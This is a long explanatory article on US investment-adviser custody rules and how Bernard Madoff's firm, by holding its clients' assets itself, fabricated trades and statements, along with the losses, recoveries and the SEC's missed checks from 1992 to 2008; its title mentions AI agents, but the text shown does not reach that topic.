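# Independent custody of client assets after the Madoff fraud, and whether AI agents should hold the assets they manage

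## What is custody, and who normally holds a client's assets?

In investment law, custody means holding a client's money or securities, or having the authority to take possession of them. An investment adviser is a person or firm that advises on or manages other people's investments for a fee. Most advisers leave the assets with a custodian, usually a bank or brokerage firm, which holds them and keeps a record of them.

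Bernard Madoff's firm in New York, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, both chose its clients' investments and held their money. It also wrote the account statements they relied on. In December 2008, Madoff admitted that the business was a fraud. The case raised the question of who, other than the person managing the assets, can confirm to a client that they exist, which is the problem custody law is meant to address.

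### The records behind one purchase

In an ordinary share purchase, quite a few people can contradict an adviser who lies about the trade. Suppose an adviser decides that a client should own 100 shares of a listed company at $50 each. The adviser records the order in its own books and sends it to a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers and on its own account. There are now two records of the order. If the adviser only pretended to place it, the broker-dealer is the only outsider at this point who could contradict the adviser.

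The next step is execution, in which the broker-dealer finds a seller, often through another broker-dealer. Both firms record the price and time, and their regulator also receives the details. When the SEC (the US Securities and Exchange Commission) examined Madoff's firm in 2004 and 2005, that regulator was the NASD, an industry body now called FINRA. The NASD collected detailed trading data from its member firms every day, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), an outside consultants' study of why those examinations failed. A dishonest broker-dealer can print a confirmation for a trade that never happened, but it will have more trouble producing the seller or a matching entry in the regulator's data.

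The shares and the money change hands at settlement, which in 2005 normally came three business days after the trade and now comes sooner. Before then, a clearing house works out what each firm owes the others. For US shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which handles virtually all trades between broker-dealers and keeps a daily database of the trades it has cleared and settled. A separate clearing house, the Options Clearing Corporation, handles options. It matters here because Madoff claimed for years to trade options in very large amounts.

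When a sale of 100 shares settles, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the US central depository, moves the shares on its books from the seller's firm to the firm that holds assets for the buyer, and no paper changes hands. DTC's records show which securities each member firm holds on any given day, so they can be used to show that a custodian claiming 40,000 shares of a company has only 3,000. The records don't identify the clients who own the shares.

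That last link exists only in the custodian's books. The custodian, which may be a bank or the same broker-dealer that executed the trade, credits the client's account with 100 shares, deducts $5,000, and sends the client a statement at the end of the quarter. The adviser may also send a report. In the release that accompanied its post-Madoff reforms, the SEC (2010) explained that the custodian's statement lets the client check the adviser's report and judge whether the transactions and fee deductions are proper. If the adviser's report lists 100 shares and the custodian's statement lists 60, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

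An auditor is an independent accountant who checks another party's accounts after the fact. The auditor's basic tool here is reconciliation, which means comparing one party's record of the assets with a record that someone else keeps. The check is only as reliable as that other record. The Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints a passage of the inspector general's findings in which a senior SEC examiner says that people who are stealing money will not "hesitate to lie or create records", so the only real verification comes from an independent third party such as DTC.

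An investigator who can demand documents therefore has several places to look. But NSCC and DTC don't deal with firms' customers, so in practice the custodian's statement is the only outside record of the holdings that the client regularly receives. If the manager is also the custodian, the client receives no outside record.

### Deciding, moving and reporting

That purchase involves three powers over a client's assets: deciding what to buy and sell, moving assets out of the account, and reporting what the account holds. An adviser can have the first without the other two because a trade at the market price changes what is in the account without taking value out of it. Under a limited authorisation from the client, the custodian accepts the adviser's orders, pays for shares as they arrive and hands over shares as the money for them arrives. Whatever the adviser buys goes into the client's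 account. If the adviser asks the custodian to wire $5,000 to the adviser's own bank, the custodian should refuse because the authorisation doesn't cover that request.

An adviser that can only trade a client's assets can still do harm by picking bad stocks, trading too often, or cherry-picking, the illegal practice of allotting winning trades to favoured accounts and losing ones to others. But it cannot simply take the money, and the client can see the losses in a statement the adviser did not write.

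The SEC (2003) drew the legal line in the same place when it first wrote a definition of custody into its rule. An adviser has custody if it holds client funds or securities "directly or indirectly", or has any authority to obtain possession of them. Authority to dispose of assets for "authorized trading" does not count. A good deal else does:

- An adviser that keeps a client's share certificate for an afternoon has custody, unless the certificate came by mistake and goes back to the sender within three business days.
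- An adviser with a power of attorney to sign cheques on the client's behalf has custody without touching anything.
- A firm that is both adviser and general partner of an investment partnership generally has custody, since a general partner can dispose of the partnership's property.
- An adviser that deducts its own fee from the client's account has custody too. Several commenters asked for an exception here. The SEC refused, because clients need the custodian's statement to see that the adviser has taken no more than its fee.

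The limits of trading authority remain contentious, particularly when delivery and payment do not happen together. On 1 October 2026, the SEC proposed an exception for "authorized discretionary trading". According to the National Law Review, the test would be whether the adviser has authority to transfer the client's assets, regardless of how the trade settles.

In 2003 the SEC estimated that 867 registered advisers, about 11 percent of the total, had custody of client assets. That is probably too low for such a broad definition of custody, because the estimate came from the advisers' own filings, and many firms that deducted fees relied on letters from SEC staff to answer "no" to the custody question. Of the 867, the SEC counted 123 broker-dealers and 33 banks that would continue to hold their own clients' assets and send those clients their statements, so these 156 firms could lawfully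 have all three powers at once.

A firm in that position can run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays investors their supposed returns from other investors' deposits. The scheme lasts as long as new deposits cover withdrawals and investors believe the balances the operator reports.

An independent custodian is neither the adviser nor under common control with it. If the custodian sends clients statements every quarter, an adviser running a fraud has to forge those statements, intercept them or get the custodian's help. Madoff didn't face this obstacle because he reported the balances himself. Advisers at smaller firms can also use their access to client assets to steal, then hide the theft with false statements. In one of several smaller cases from 2009 that the SEC listed, it alleged that the sole owner of Stratum Wealth Management took more than $400,000 from a client's account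 over nearly a year and falsified the client's statements.

### The custody rule before Madoff

The SEC adopted its custody rule for advisers, rule 206(4)-2 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, in a three-page release in 1962. *Regulation of Custodial Practices Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (Plaze, 2019), by a lawyer and former deputy director of the SEC's investment management division, describes its requirements. Advisers had to keep clients' securities separate from their own, mark them with the client's name and store them somewhere reasonably safe from destruction or loss. They had to keep clients' cash in a bank account. Once a year, an independent accountant hired by the adviser had to make an unannounced visit to examine the securities. The rule did not define custody, which was hardly necessary when securities were paper certificates.

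Over the next four decades, securities became entries on the books of banks and brokers, so an adviser could control assets it had never physically held. SEC staff responded with letters telling individual firms whether they had custody and whether they could skip the yearly examination. Plaze counted almost 90 such letters, which together formed a second set of rules that even specialists found hard to follow. But SEC inspectors were still finding paper securities certificates in some advisers' office files, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Custody Rule* (2003).

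The 2003 rewrite required advisers with custody to keep client assets with a qualified custodian, with a few exceptions such as certain privately offered securities. A qualified custodian could be a bank or savings association, a registered broker-dealer, a registered futures commission merchant (a broker in futures contracts), or a foreign financial institution that keeps customers' assets separate from its own. The SEC later noted that regulators oversee the custody business of all these institutions. If the custodian sent statements directly to clients at least quarterly, the adviser no longer needed the surprise examination. Funds that pooled many investors' money could send out audited yearly accounts instead of the statements.

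The SEC had a reasonable argument for this exchange. An accountant who arrives once a year may find that the assets are already gone, as Plaze recounts, whereas clients who receive quarterly statements from the custodian can spot a strange withdrawal early. The statements also give the adviser a reason not to steal, since a single client who reads one carefully could expose the theft. This argument assumes that the adviser and the custodian are separate, but the 2003 rule did not require that. An adviser that was itself a bank or broker-dealer could be its own qualified custodian, or use an affiliate, so some clients received the statements meant to protect them from the adviser's misconduct from the adviser itself or its affiliate. In those cases, the SEC relied on the custody rules of the banking and brokerage regulators.

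This gap does not fully explain why Madoff's fraud lasted so long. Since 1997 the rule had covered only advisers registered with the SEC, and Madoff's firm, a broker-dealer, had registered as an adviser only two years before the fraud came to light. A stricter custody rule for registered advisers would therefore not have applied to him for most of the preceding decade. The SEC still blamed the fraud partly on weak custody rules, and in December 2009 it adopted amendments aimed at advisers that hold client assets themselves or through an affiliate.

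### The Madoff case from first complaint to sentence

Sixteen years passed between the first complaint about Madoff's operation and his arrest. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* found that the SEC received six substantive complaints in that time, or eight if the three versions of one complaint are counted separately.

- June 1992: Two customers of Avellino & Bienes, a firm that took in investors' money and placed it with Madoff, gave SEC staff information about their investments. A staff memo of 24 June, the SEC's *In the Matter of King Arthur* (1992), concluded that the firm had been selling unregistered securities. The SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme, but at Avellino & Bienes and not at Madoff's firm.
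- 17 November 1992: The SEC sued Avellino & Bienes and its two principals for running an unregistered investment company since about 1984.
- May 2001: Two financial publications, *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's*, questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady.
- May 2003: A hedge fund manager sent the SEC a detailed complaint. Among the worries on his list, the SEC Office of Inspector General notes, was that Madoff had no independent custodian. SEC staff examined the firm in 2004, and another SEC office examined it again in 2005 after finding sceptical emails at a different adviser.
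- May 2006: Madoff testified to SEC enforcement staff and gave them his account number at DTC.
- 11 December 2008: Federal authorities announced his arrest in the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Investment Adviser and Former Chairman of Nasdaq Stock Market Arrested* (2008). The SEC (2008) sued him the same day, alleging a $50 billion fraud. Shortly before, he had told two senior employees that his advisory business was "basically, a giant Ponzi scheme".
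- 12 March 2009: Madoff pleaded guilty to eleven counts, including securities fraud, investment adviser fraud, money laundering and perjury.
- 29 June 2009: Judge Denny Chin sentenced him to 150 years in prison, the maximum. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Bernard Madoff Sentenced to 150 Years in Prison* (2009) also records a forfeiture order of about $170.8 billion, a figure for the proceeds and property involved in certain of his crimes and not for what investors lost.

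## How did holding the assets let Madoff hide the fraud?

Madoff's clients sent their money to his own firm and trusted it to buy shares and hold them. No bank or other broker was expecting to receive those shares on a client's behalf, so nobody outside the firm could notice that they never arrived. The clients' only evidence of the purchases was the firm's own confirmations and statements, which Madoff's staff could write however they liked.

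### The account where the money stayed

Madoff pleaded guilty in March 2009. In the plea transcript, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), he says he put clients' money in an account at Chase Manhattan Bank and never invested it as he had promised. When clients asked for profits or principal, he paid them from the same account, using money that belonged to them or to other clients.

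The amounts became public in January 2014, when JPMorgan Chase, which by then included Chase Manhattan, signed a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but agree to drop them later if the company keeps to the terms. The bank admitted the facts set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014). Between 1986 and Madoff's arrest, about $150 billion went into a group of linked accounts that prosecutors called the 703 Account, almost all of it from Madoff's investors. Madoff used none of it to buy the shares, corporate bonds or options he had promised. He did put spare cash into government securities and commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, so the firm owned some real investments, but not the shares and options on the clients' statements.

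Madoff certified on an SEC form that his firm had custody of its clients' securities, and he later admitted that this was false. The firm did have custody of the clients' money, in the legal sense of holding it, but not of the securities he claimed to have bought, because he had never bought them.

### Trades written after the prices were known

Frank DiPascali oversaw much of the paperwork. He joined the firm in 1975, straight from high school, and by the early 1990s he ran a major part of the advisory business under Madoff. When he pleaded guilty in August 2009, he explained that he had looked up past share prices and entered purchases and sales in clients' accounts as if they had happened at the time (*United States of America v. Frank DiPascali*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009). For certain clients, he added invented trades so that their statements showed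 the returns Madoff had chosen.

Suppose it is 31 March, and a $10 million account needs to show a 1 percent gain for the month, or $100,000. An employee finds a share that traded at $50 on 5 March and at $52 on 20 March. He enters a purchase of 50,000 shares dated 5 March and a sale dated 20 March, and the account shows a $100,000 gain before commission. Both prices are genuine, so a client who looks them up will find nothing wrong.

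Backdating a purchase doesn't work with an independent custodian, unless the custodian takes part in the fraud. A real purchase on 5 March had to settle three business days later, moving 50,000 shares into the client's account and $2.5 million out of it. A firm that invents the purchase on 31 March is too late to make those transfers, so the custodian's books show neither. Madoff's firm kept those books itself, so it could record the arrival of the shares when it invented the purchase.

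In an honest account, the trades determine the return, but Madoff's firm set the return first and varied it by client. The SEC alleged that the backdated trades generated 10 to 17 percent a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Madoff CFO pleads guilty in court in NYC*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2009) alleged in its criminal charges that Madoff had promised certain clients up to about 46 percent.

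Nobody could have done this by hand for thousands of accounts. DiPascali supervised the creation of computer programs for the accounts and compiled past prices and trading volumes, according to *Madoff's Assistant*, SEC Actions' summary of the SEC's complaint against him. The firm sent out millions of pages of statements. Madoff told the court that clients could not tell from these documents that the trades had never happened.

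Regulators could ask for more than clients could, so the firm needed more false records for them. In January 2006 DiPascali and others used data from the internet to make up trade blotters, the daily lists of a firm's trades, and gave them to the SEC. Madoff also claimed to trade in European markets, so money had to move between New York and London. DiPascali worked out what the firm would have earned from the four cents a share it charged clients in commission if the trades had been real. In March 2007 the London office wired about $14 million to New York to match one such figure, which equals the commission on about 350 million shares.

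The Lincoln Daily News (2009) reported that the SEC later said the fraud lasted so long partly because DiPascali succeeded in producing false books. Prosecutors told the court that some of the money from the London transfers came back to pay the firm's expenses, and that at times the firm could not have operated without cash from the fraud. Madoff disputed this, saying that his firm's other businesses, which traded on its own account and quoted prices to other traders, were honest and profitable.

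### The strategy and its steady returns

Madoff told many clients that he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He said he would buy shares in a selection of companies from the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, that together moved much like the index. He would also buy and sell options to limit losses. In the usual version of the strategy, the investor buys put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price, and sells call options, which give someone else the right to buy at a fixed price. The puts limit the loss if the market falls, and the money from selling the calls helps pay for them, but the calls also cap the gain if the market rises. Madoff said he would also leave the market at times and hold Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt.

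Suppose the index stands at 100. The investor buys puts that allow a sale at 97, and sells calls at 103 for about the same price. If the index is at 90 when the options expire, the investor loses about 3 percent. If it is at 110, the investor gains about 3 percent. But if it is at 98, the puts are worthless and the investor loses 2 percent, the same as someone with no options. This is a real strategy, and it limits losses in bad months but doesn't prevent them. To earn the gains he reported through every downturn, Madoff would have had to be in Treasury bills nearly every time the market was about to fall.

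In 1998 JPMorgan's private bank, which serves wealthy customers, reviewed the account of a customer who had invested heavily with Madoff. The customer's reported investments had grown from $183 million at the end of 1986 to $1.7 billion, and Madoff had reported gains throughout, even during the crash of October 1987.

Several people at the bank had doubts. Two of them had met Madoff in about 1993 and couldn't understand how his quarterly returns stayed so even. One later said they had concluded that he might be smoothing the results with profits from another part of his firm. In December 1998 a manager at one of the bank's investment funds wrote that the returns were "possibly too good to be true" but went no further. The returns alone could not show whether Madoff was smoothing his results or inventing them, because the figures would look much the same either way. The only way to tell was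 to check whether the shares existed.

The gains of 1987 also bear on the disputed question of when the fraud began. Madoff told the court that it started in the early 1990s, during a recession, when he felt compelled to satisfy institutional clients who expected to beat the market. DiPascali said he realised in the late 1980s or early 1990s that the trades were fake, but that only dates his own knowledge. Prosecutors said at Madoff's plea hearing that the scheme went back at least to the 1980s, and when they charged JPMorgan in 2014, they said at least the 1970s. Madoff's date is probably too late. An adviser really trading shares could have avoided a loss in October 1987, but unbroken gains through the crash and the later downturns look more like invention.

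### Why withdrawals ended the scheme

Every month of invented gains adds to what the firm appears to owe its clients. If a client deposits $10 million and the firm reports gains of 10 percent a year, compounded, the client's statement shows about $19.5 million after seven years. Because no trades earned anything, the firm has at most the original $10 million plus any bank interest, and less if the operator has spent some of it or paid it to other clients.

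| Years since the deposit | Balance on the statement | Most cash available | Cash per dollar reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $19.5 million | $10 million | 51 cents |
| 14 | $38.0 million | $10 million | 26 cents |
| 21 | $74.0 million | $10 million | 14 cents |

Now suppose that ten clients each deposit $10 million on the same day. After seven years the firm has $100 million, but the balances on the ten statements add up to about $195 million. The first five clients to leave can withdraw their full balances, about $97.4 million in all, which leaves $2.6 million for the other five. The clients who got their money will probably tell their friends that Madoff paid promptly.

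The operator can delay this with new deposits, though each one starts a new balance that has to grow. Slow withdrawals also help. A client who deposits $10 million and withdraws only the reported profit of $1 million a year will have taken out the whole deposit after ten years, while the statement still shows a balance of $10 million.

Madoff's cash peaked in August 2008 at about $5.6 billion, held in the 703 Account. That was less than 9% of the roughly $65 billion that his clients' accounts showed at the end. Over the next four months, Madoff paid out billions of dollars to customers. When the firm collapsed, it had about $234 million in cash and similar holdings at JPMorgan and about $300 million in total assets. Even DiPascali, who knew that the trades were fake, told the court he had long thought Madoff had other assets to sell if clients wanted their money back.

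### The feeder funds

Much of the new money came from feeder funds, which collected money from their own investors and passed it to Madoff to manage. On 3 January 2007, $757.2 million reached the 703 Account, almost all of it from feeder funds. That was 27 times the daily average for the previous 90 days.

Feeder funds also made it harder for investors to see where their information came from. Investors received reports from the funds' managers, who were separate from Madoff but got their figures for the Madoff account from his firm. A fund could add up its holdings correctly, and hire an accountant to check the sums, without anyone confirming that the shares existed. Naming a separate custodian did not necessarily help, because some European funds' custodians left the assets with Madoff's firm.

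In 2006 and 2007, JPMorgan's London office added another layer by issuing notes whose returns followed those of particular feeder funds. The bank invested about $343 million of its own money in the funds to cover what it might owe on the notes. So the payments on a JPMorgan note could depend on trades that Madoff's staff had made up.

JPMorgan's risk staff concluded that the market posed little risk if Madoff was following his stated strategy, and that the main risk was fraud at his firm, which they called "extremely unlikely". In June 2007 JPMorgan's investment bank asked for permission to issue far more notes, which would have put about $1.14 billion at risk. The chief risk officer turned the request down. Madoff had refused to let JPMorgan examine his firm directly, and the officer wrote that the bank didn't do billion-dollar "trust me deals". One senior colleague found it hard to believe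 that a fraud could have gone on for years at a firm with so many regulators.

The feeder funds' managers had better access to Madoff than most people, but they don't seem to have used it. In October 2008 a JPMorgan analyst wrote that they appeared to be afraid of him, and that nobody dared to ask serious questions while the performance was good.

### How much the clients lost

Most of the $65 billion on the final statements never existed. In the example above, a client whose statement shows $19.5 million has lost $10 million of principal, and the other $9.5 million is invented. News reports sometimes gave the whole amount as the loss. Courthouse News, for instance, put the cost to investors at more than $64 billion. Irving Picard, the trustee liquidating the firm, put customers' lost principal at $17.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Madoff Victims' Recovery Rises to Nearly $10.5bn*.

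A customer's lost principal is the amount deposited minus the amount withdrawn. A client who deposited $10 million and withdrew $4 million has lost $6 million, whatever the last statement showed. If the client had instead withdrawn $12 million, $2 million of it would be other people's money, and the trustee could sue to recover it. Fortune (2018) reported that lawsuits against such customers had produced most of the cash recovered by then.

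The Madoff Trustee (2026) reported recoveries and recovery agreements worth about $15.485 billion by 21 August 2026. Feeder funds account for a good part of that. Two Kingate funds settled for $860 million, Thema International agreed to pay about $687 million, and Herald and Primeo together settled for about $497 million.

The trustee has accepted customer claims that total more than the lost principal. Picard (2026), in *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report*, gave a total of $20.315 billion for accepted claims at the end of March 2026. One reason is that a fund that returns its earlier withdrawals may receive a larger claim in exchange. Maxam, a feeder fund, had a claim of about $215 million for its lost principal. Maxam and related parties agreed to a $97.8 million settlement that returned all their withdrawals, and the trustee accepted a claim of about $276 million.

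By the end of March 2026 the trustee had paid 1,547 accounts in full. Another 744 customers had received about 73 percent of each claim and were still waiting for the rest. Customers with small claims did best because the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which the brokerage industry funds, advances up to $500,000 per account. The corporation also covers the costs of the liquidation, about $2.8 billion so far, so they don't reduce what customers get back.

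People who invested through feeder funds could also apply to the Madoff Victim Fund, a separate government fund that distributed seized assets. It paid $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims, covering an average of 93.71 percent of their verified losses, according to The Yeshiva World's *Madoff Victim Fund Completes Final Payout, Recoups $4.3 Billion for Swindled Investors*. Most victims had lost less than $500,000, Daily Voice reported. Madoff's firm had more than 4,000 client accounts when it collapsed, so many more people had money in the scheme than its client list indicated.

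### Which outside records would have exposed which lies

An independent custodian's statement would have exposed the lie that a client owned particular shares, because it would have shown a large cash balance and no shares, or a withdrawal the client had not requested.

The records of DTC, the central depository, would have shown that the firm lied about holding the shares listed on all its clients' statements. Madoff's staff seem to have prepared for a check of those records. The SEC alleged that DiPascali helped fake DTC reports, according to Courthouse News, so an examiner had to get the figures directly from DTC.

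An honest audit would have compared the firm's list of shares with DTC's records and its cash with the bank's, and shown that the firm couldn't meet its obligations. If a firm takes clients' money to buy shares and doesn't buy them, it still owes the clients that money, and its accounts should include the debt. Madoff admitted that the audit reports he filed with the SEC misstated the firm's liabilities because he had not bought the securities. Prosecutors said the accounts also included false certifications that the audits met professional standards. His auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a small accounting firm that the JPMorgan analyst called an "odd choice" for a business of that size. David Friehling, who did the audits, pleaded not guilty to criminal charges in July 2009, as the Los Angeles Times reported, and changed his plea to guilty that November.

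The bank had accurate records all along, which showed clients' money coming in and going out to other clients, with none spent on shares. These records could have exposed Madoff's lie that he had invested the money. He might have replied that he paid for the shares from another account, but he would then have had to show where that account got the money.

Few people at JPMorgan looked at the records that way. The banker who handled the relationship from the mid-1990s until early 2008 thought the 703 Account paid for rent and other routine expenses, and that Madoff's firm kept perhaps tens of millions of dollars at the bank. But from about 2005 the account sometimes held well over $1 billion. The bank's software flagged unusual activity in January 2007 and again in July 2008. Both times, the staff who investigated tried to open the file on Madoff's business, got an error message, looked at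 his firm's website and closed the alert.

In the 1990s Madoff and the wealthy private bank customer moved tens of millions of dollars in a circle almost every day, partly through an account Madoff had at another bank. The transfers made Madoff's balance at JPMorgan look larger than it was, which earned him extra interest. In about 1996 the other bank investigated, found no legitimate business purpose, closed Madoff's account and reported the transfers to the authorities. JPMorgan let them continue between its own accounts until 2003, and in December 2001 alone they came to about $6.8 billion. Some of the $150 billion that passed through the 703 Account was therefore probably the same money counted more than once, so the total is a poor guide to how much investors put in.

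When the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) announced its case against JPMorgan, it said the bank had "plenty of reasons to be uniquely suspicious" of Madoff. The bank agreed to pay $1.7 billion, which the government planned to distribute to victims.

Some JPMorgan staff suspected Madoff of fraud before his arrest. In October 2008 a JPMorgan analyst in London wrote that the bank could not confirm Madoff's trades or even that anyone held the assets. Later that month the bank told a British crime agency that his returns were probably too good to be true. It also asked to withdraw more than $300 million of its own money from the feeder funds. Nobody passed these concerns to the US staff responsible for detecting money laundering, and the bank filed no suspicious activity report in the United States until after the arrest.

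## What did the SEC miss, and would one check have exposed it?

Days after Madoff's arrest in December 2008, the SEC's chairman asked the agency's inspector general to find out why staff had dismissed years of warnings about him. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), known as No. 509, covers the whole failure in 457 pages. A month later the office published No. 468, a study by outside consultants of the SEC's examinations of Madoff's firm. The consultants made some of the checks that SEC staff had left out, so their figures show what an examiner would have found in 2005.

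In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992 onwards by taking some basic steps and following them up. The most important step was to verify Madoff's trading with someone other than Madoff, and nobody at the SEC did that in 16 years.

### The examination of 1992

In 1992, the SEC suspected Avellino & Bienes of running a Ponzi scheme. The firm had offered "special" customers investments it described as 100 percent safe. SEC staff learned that it had placed all the money with Madoff, who had supposedly gone years without a loss. In November, they sent examiners to Madoff's firm.

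The examiners had the right task, which the SEC (1992) report of 20 November describes as verifying the securities that Madoff's firm carried for Avellino & Bienes. They had account statements for August, September and October, and planned to compare them with DTC's records of the securities that the firm kept apart for customers. An investigator later read this part of the file aloud in an SEC interview, but the witness remembered almost nothing about it. However, the examiners got the DTC records from Madoff instead of from DTC, so both sets of records came from his office.

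Madoff's staff could produce whatever paperwork the comparison needed. DiPascali testified at a later trial that Annette Bongiorno, a defendant who had run the advisory unit, created fresh sets of fake share purchases for new Avellino & Bienes statements (Carrier Management, 2013).

The SEC made sure that Avellino & Bienes's customers got their money back but took no steps to investigate Madoff. The repayment showed that Madoff could raise the cash, but not that the assets existed. Kotz found that staff seemed not to have considered that Madoff might have taken the cash from other clients. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that records from DTC itself would have exposed the fraud that year.

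### The warnings from 2000 to 2004

Harry Markopolos, a former money manager, sent the SEC three versions of a complaint, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. He argued that Madoff's returns were impossibly consistent and that the market could not supply the options Madoff claimed to trade. The first two versions did not lead to an examination, and neither did sceptical articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* in 2001, although there is evidence that the head of the SEC's examination office thought the *Barron's* article justified one.

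The hedge fund manager who complained in May 2003 worked for a firm that had twice looked into investing with Madoff, in 1998 and 2003. The firm wanted to know why his accounts held only cash at each month's end, why his fees were unusual, and why his returns had been unrelated to the stock market for more than ten years. It also doubted that enough options existed for the $8 billion to $10 billion he was supposedly trading.

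Simple arithmetic explains the doubt about options. An option on the S&P 100 covers 100 times the value of the index, so if the index stands at 500, one option covers $50,000 of shares. Protecting $8 billion therefore takes 160,000 put options, and the strategy also calls for a similar number of call options. Madoff said he traded these on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which publishes its trading volume, but the manager's firm could not find his trades in the published figures.

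In April 2004, SEC examiners visiting a different investment adviser found internal emails about that firm's investment with Madoff. One email reasoned that Madoff could not be trading his options on an exchange, because the volume there was too small, or privately with banks or dealers, because nobody could find enough firms willing to take the other side. That left the possibility that he was not trading the options at all. The examiners recognized this, and saw in the emails "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

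Both warnings came from professionals whom SEC staff considered credible. The SEC still took more than six months to start an examination after the hedge fund manager's complaint, and eight months to start another after the discovery of the emails. The New York office was waiting for a particular examiner who supposedly understood options.

### The Washington examination of 2004

The SEC's examination office in Washington, the Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations, acted in December 2003, after colleagues in the enforcement division passed on a tip about front-running. In front-running, a broker that has received a large customer order trades for itself first, to profit when the order moves the price. This was a reasonable explanation for Madoff's returns, since his firm also executed trades for other brokers and could see their orders in advance. Managers chose to look for front-running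 because their examiners specialised in it. But front-running could explain the returns only if Madoff was trading. The hedge fund manager's complaint had given reasons to doubt that he was, and it did not mention front-running.

Even this narrow examination needed trading data from outside the firm. Walker (2003), an SEC attorney, circulated a draft of the *NASD Document Request Letter re: Madoff Securities*, dated 17 December. The draft asked the NASD, the industry regulator, for every share trade Madoff's firm had executed since January 2001, with the time, price, number of shares and the firm on the other side.

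The staff never sent the letter. They said reviewing the data would take too long, which may well have been true of the request as drafted, because it covered two to three years of trading by a busy broker-dealer. But they could have asked for less data, since the consultants later made their point with 14 stocks and four days of trading.

The examiners went to Madoff's firm for information instead. They wrote to it on 6 January 2004, and in a draft follow-up addressed to Madoff's brother Peter, the chief compliance officer, the SEC (2004) asked for a spreadsheet of the firm's 2003 trading. That month at least one manager telephoned the hedge fund manager's firm and discussed whether Madoff was really carrying out his strategy, but nobody changed the examination plan. Some examiners never saw the complaint.

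Supervisors eventually moved the SEC examiners to a review of mutual funds. The examiners did not return to Madoff and wrote no closing report.

### The New York examination of 2005

The SEC's Northeast Regional Office in New York began its own examination without knowing about the one in Washington, which nobody had entered in the agency's tracking system. The New York examiners learned of it from Madoff in May 2005. Like the Washington examiners, they were looking for front-running, but they were also looking for cherry-picking.

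Madoff first told the examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He also said that he had stopped using options in January 2004. The examiners could have caught that lie by reading their own files, which held trade confirmations from Madoff's firm for Fairfield Sentry, one of the largest feeder funds. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, confirmations for that fund showed trading in S&P 100 options in 2005.

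The SEC came closest to an outside check when it contacted Barclays Bank, which Madoff said cleared trades for his brokers in London. In early May the office asked Barclays for records of all trading on behalf of Fairfield Sentry and another feeder fund, Kingate, and in any account Madoff controlled. Barclays replied in mid-May that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account, but that there had been no recent transactions in it. The bank added that a Madoff company had a trading relationship with its British affiliate, Barclays Capital Securities.

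The reply was suspicious, but it had an obvious innocent explanation. The next step was to write to the affiliate, and no one did. According to an extract from No. 509 on the Hedge Fund Law Blog, the assistant director who received the reply assumed that Madoff must have traded through a foreign broker. The examiners did not recall ever seeing the reply. When a supervisor told them later in May to confirm how Madoff executed and settled his trades, they asked Madoff and relied on what he said, although one examiner found him "somewhat vague".

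On 2 June an examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running. This should have reopened the question of where his returns came from, but the examiner noted that Madoff's timing was excellent and guessed, without any analysis, that he had good information about orders in Europe. The supervisor later admitted that they never found out how Madoff earned his returns. Both teams had also been surprised to discover that his little-known advisory business made much more money than his famous trading firm, but neither saw this as a reason for concern.

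In mid-June the examiners asked to visit the feeder funds. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from Madoff. Large withdrawals would have ended the fraud, as they did three years later.

### The enforcement investigation of 2006

Markopolos's third complaint, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", from October 2005, listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". This time the SEC's enforcement division opened an investigation, but Benefits Canada reported that the attorney who did most of the work had joined the SEC only 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation. A branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not pick up the thick file he offered, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

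Most of the investigation dealt with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his feeder funds had disclosed enough to their investors. Staff asked the NASD about Madoff's options positions on a particular date and learned that he had none, but they did not follow up. They also drafted a letter seeking documents from his supposed trading partners in Europe, but decided not to send it.

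On 17 May 2006, two days before Madoff was due to testify, an NASD official answered what he called "extremely basic questions" from SEC staff about options. He advised them to do more homework before meeting Madoff, but they went ahead with the testimony on the 19th. Madoff testified that all his advisory clients' trades cleared through his account at DTC, and that DTC held those clients' positions separately. He gave the staff the account number.

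The 19th was a Friday, and Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected the SEC to call DTC on Monday morning and "was astonished" when it didn't. The fraud continued for another two and a half years.

In June the staff learned of 86 more accounts that Madoff had not disclosed. He told them by telephone that only five of these followed the same strategy as his large clients. In notes on the call, the SEC (2006) staff wrote that this "seems to be correct", since the options data showed positions for only five of the accounts. But only a custodian's books show which client holds which positions, so the data probably came from Madoff's firm, which had made up trading records for the SEC six months earlier.

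Madoff had to register as an adviser later that year, which made him subject to examination by the SEC's adviser specialists, who never came.

Two other informants gave the SEC specific leads. An anonymous investor wrote in October 2005 that he had withdrawn more than $5 million because he suspected "a highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale". In December 2006 a "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed more than $10 billion belonging to a dead client with his firm's money and kept the gains. The same person wrote again in March 2008, alleging that Madoff kept two sets of records, the more interesting one on a computer he always carried. None of these letters led the SEC to ask DTC what the firm held.

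### What DTC and the market regulator would have shown

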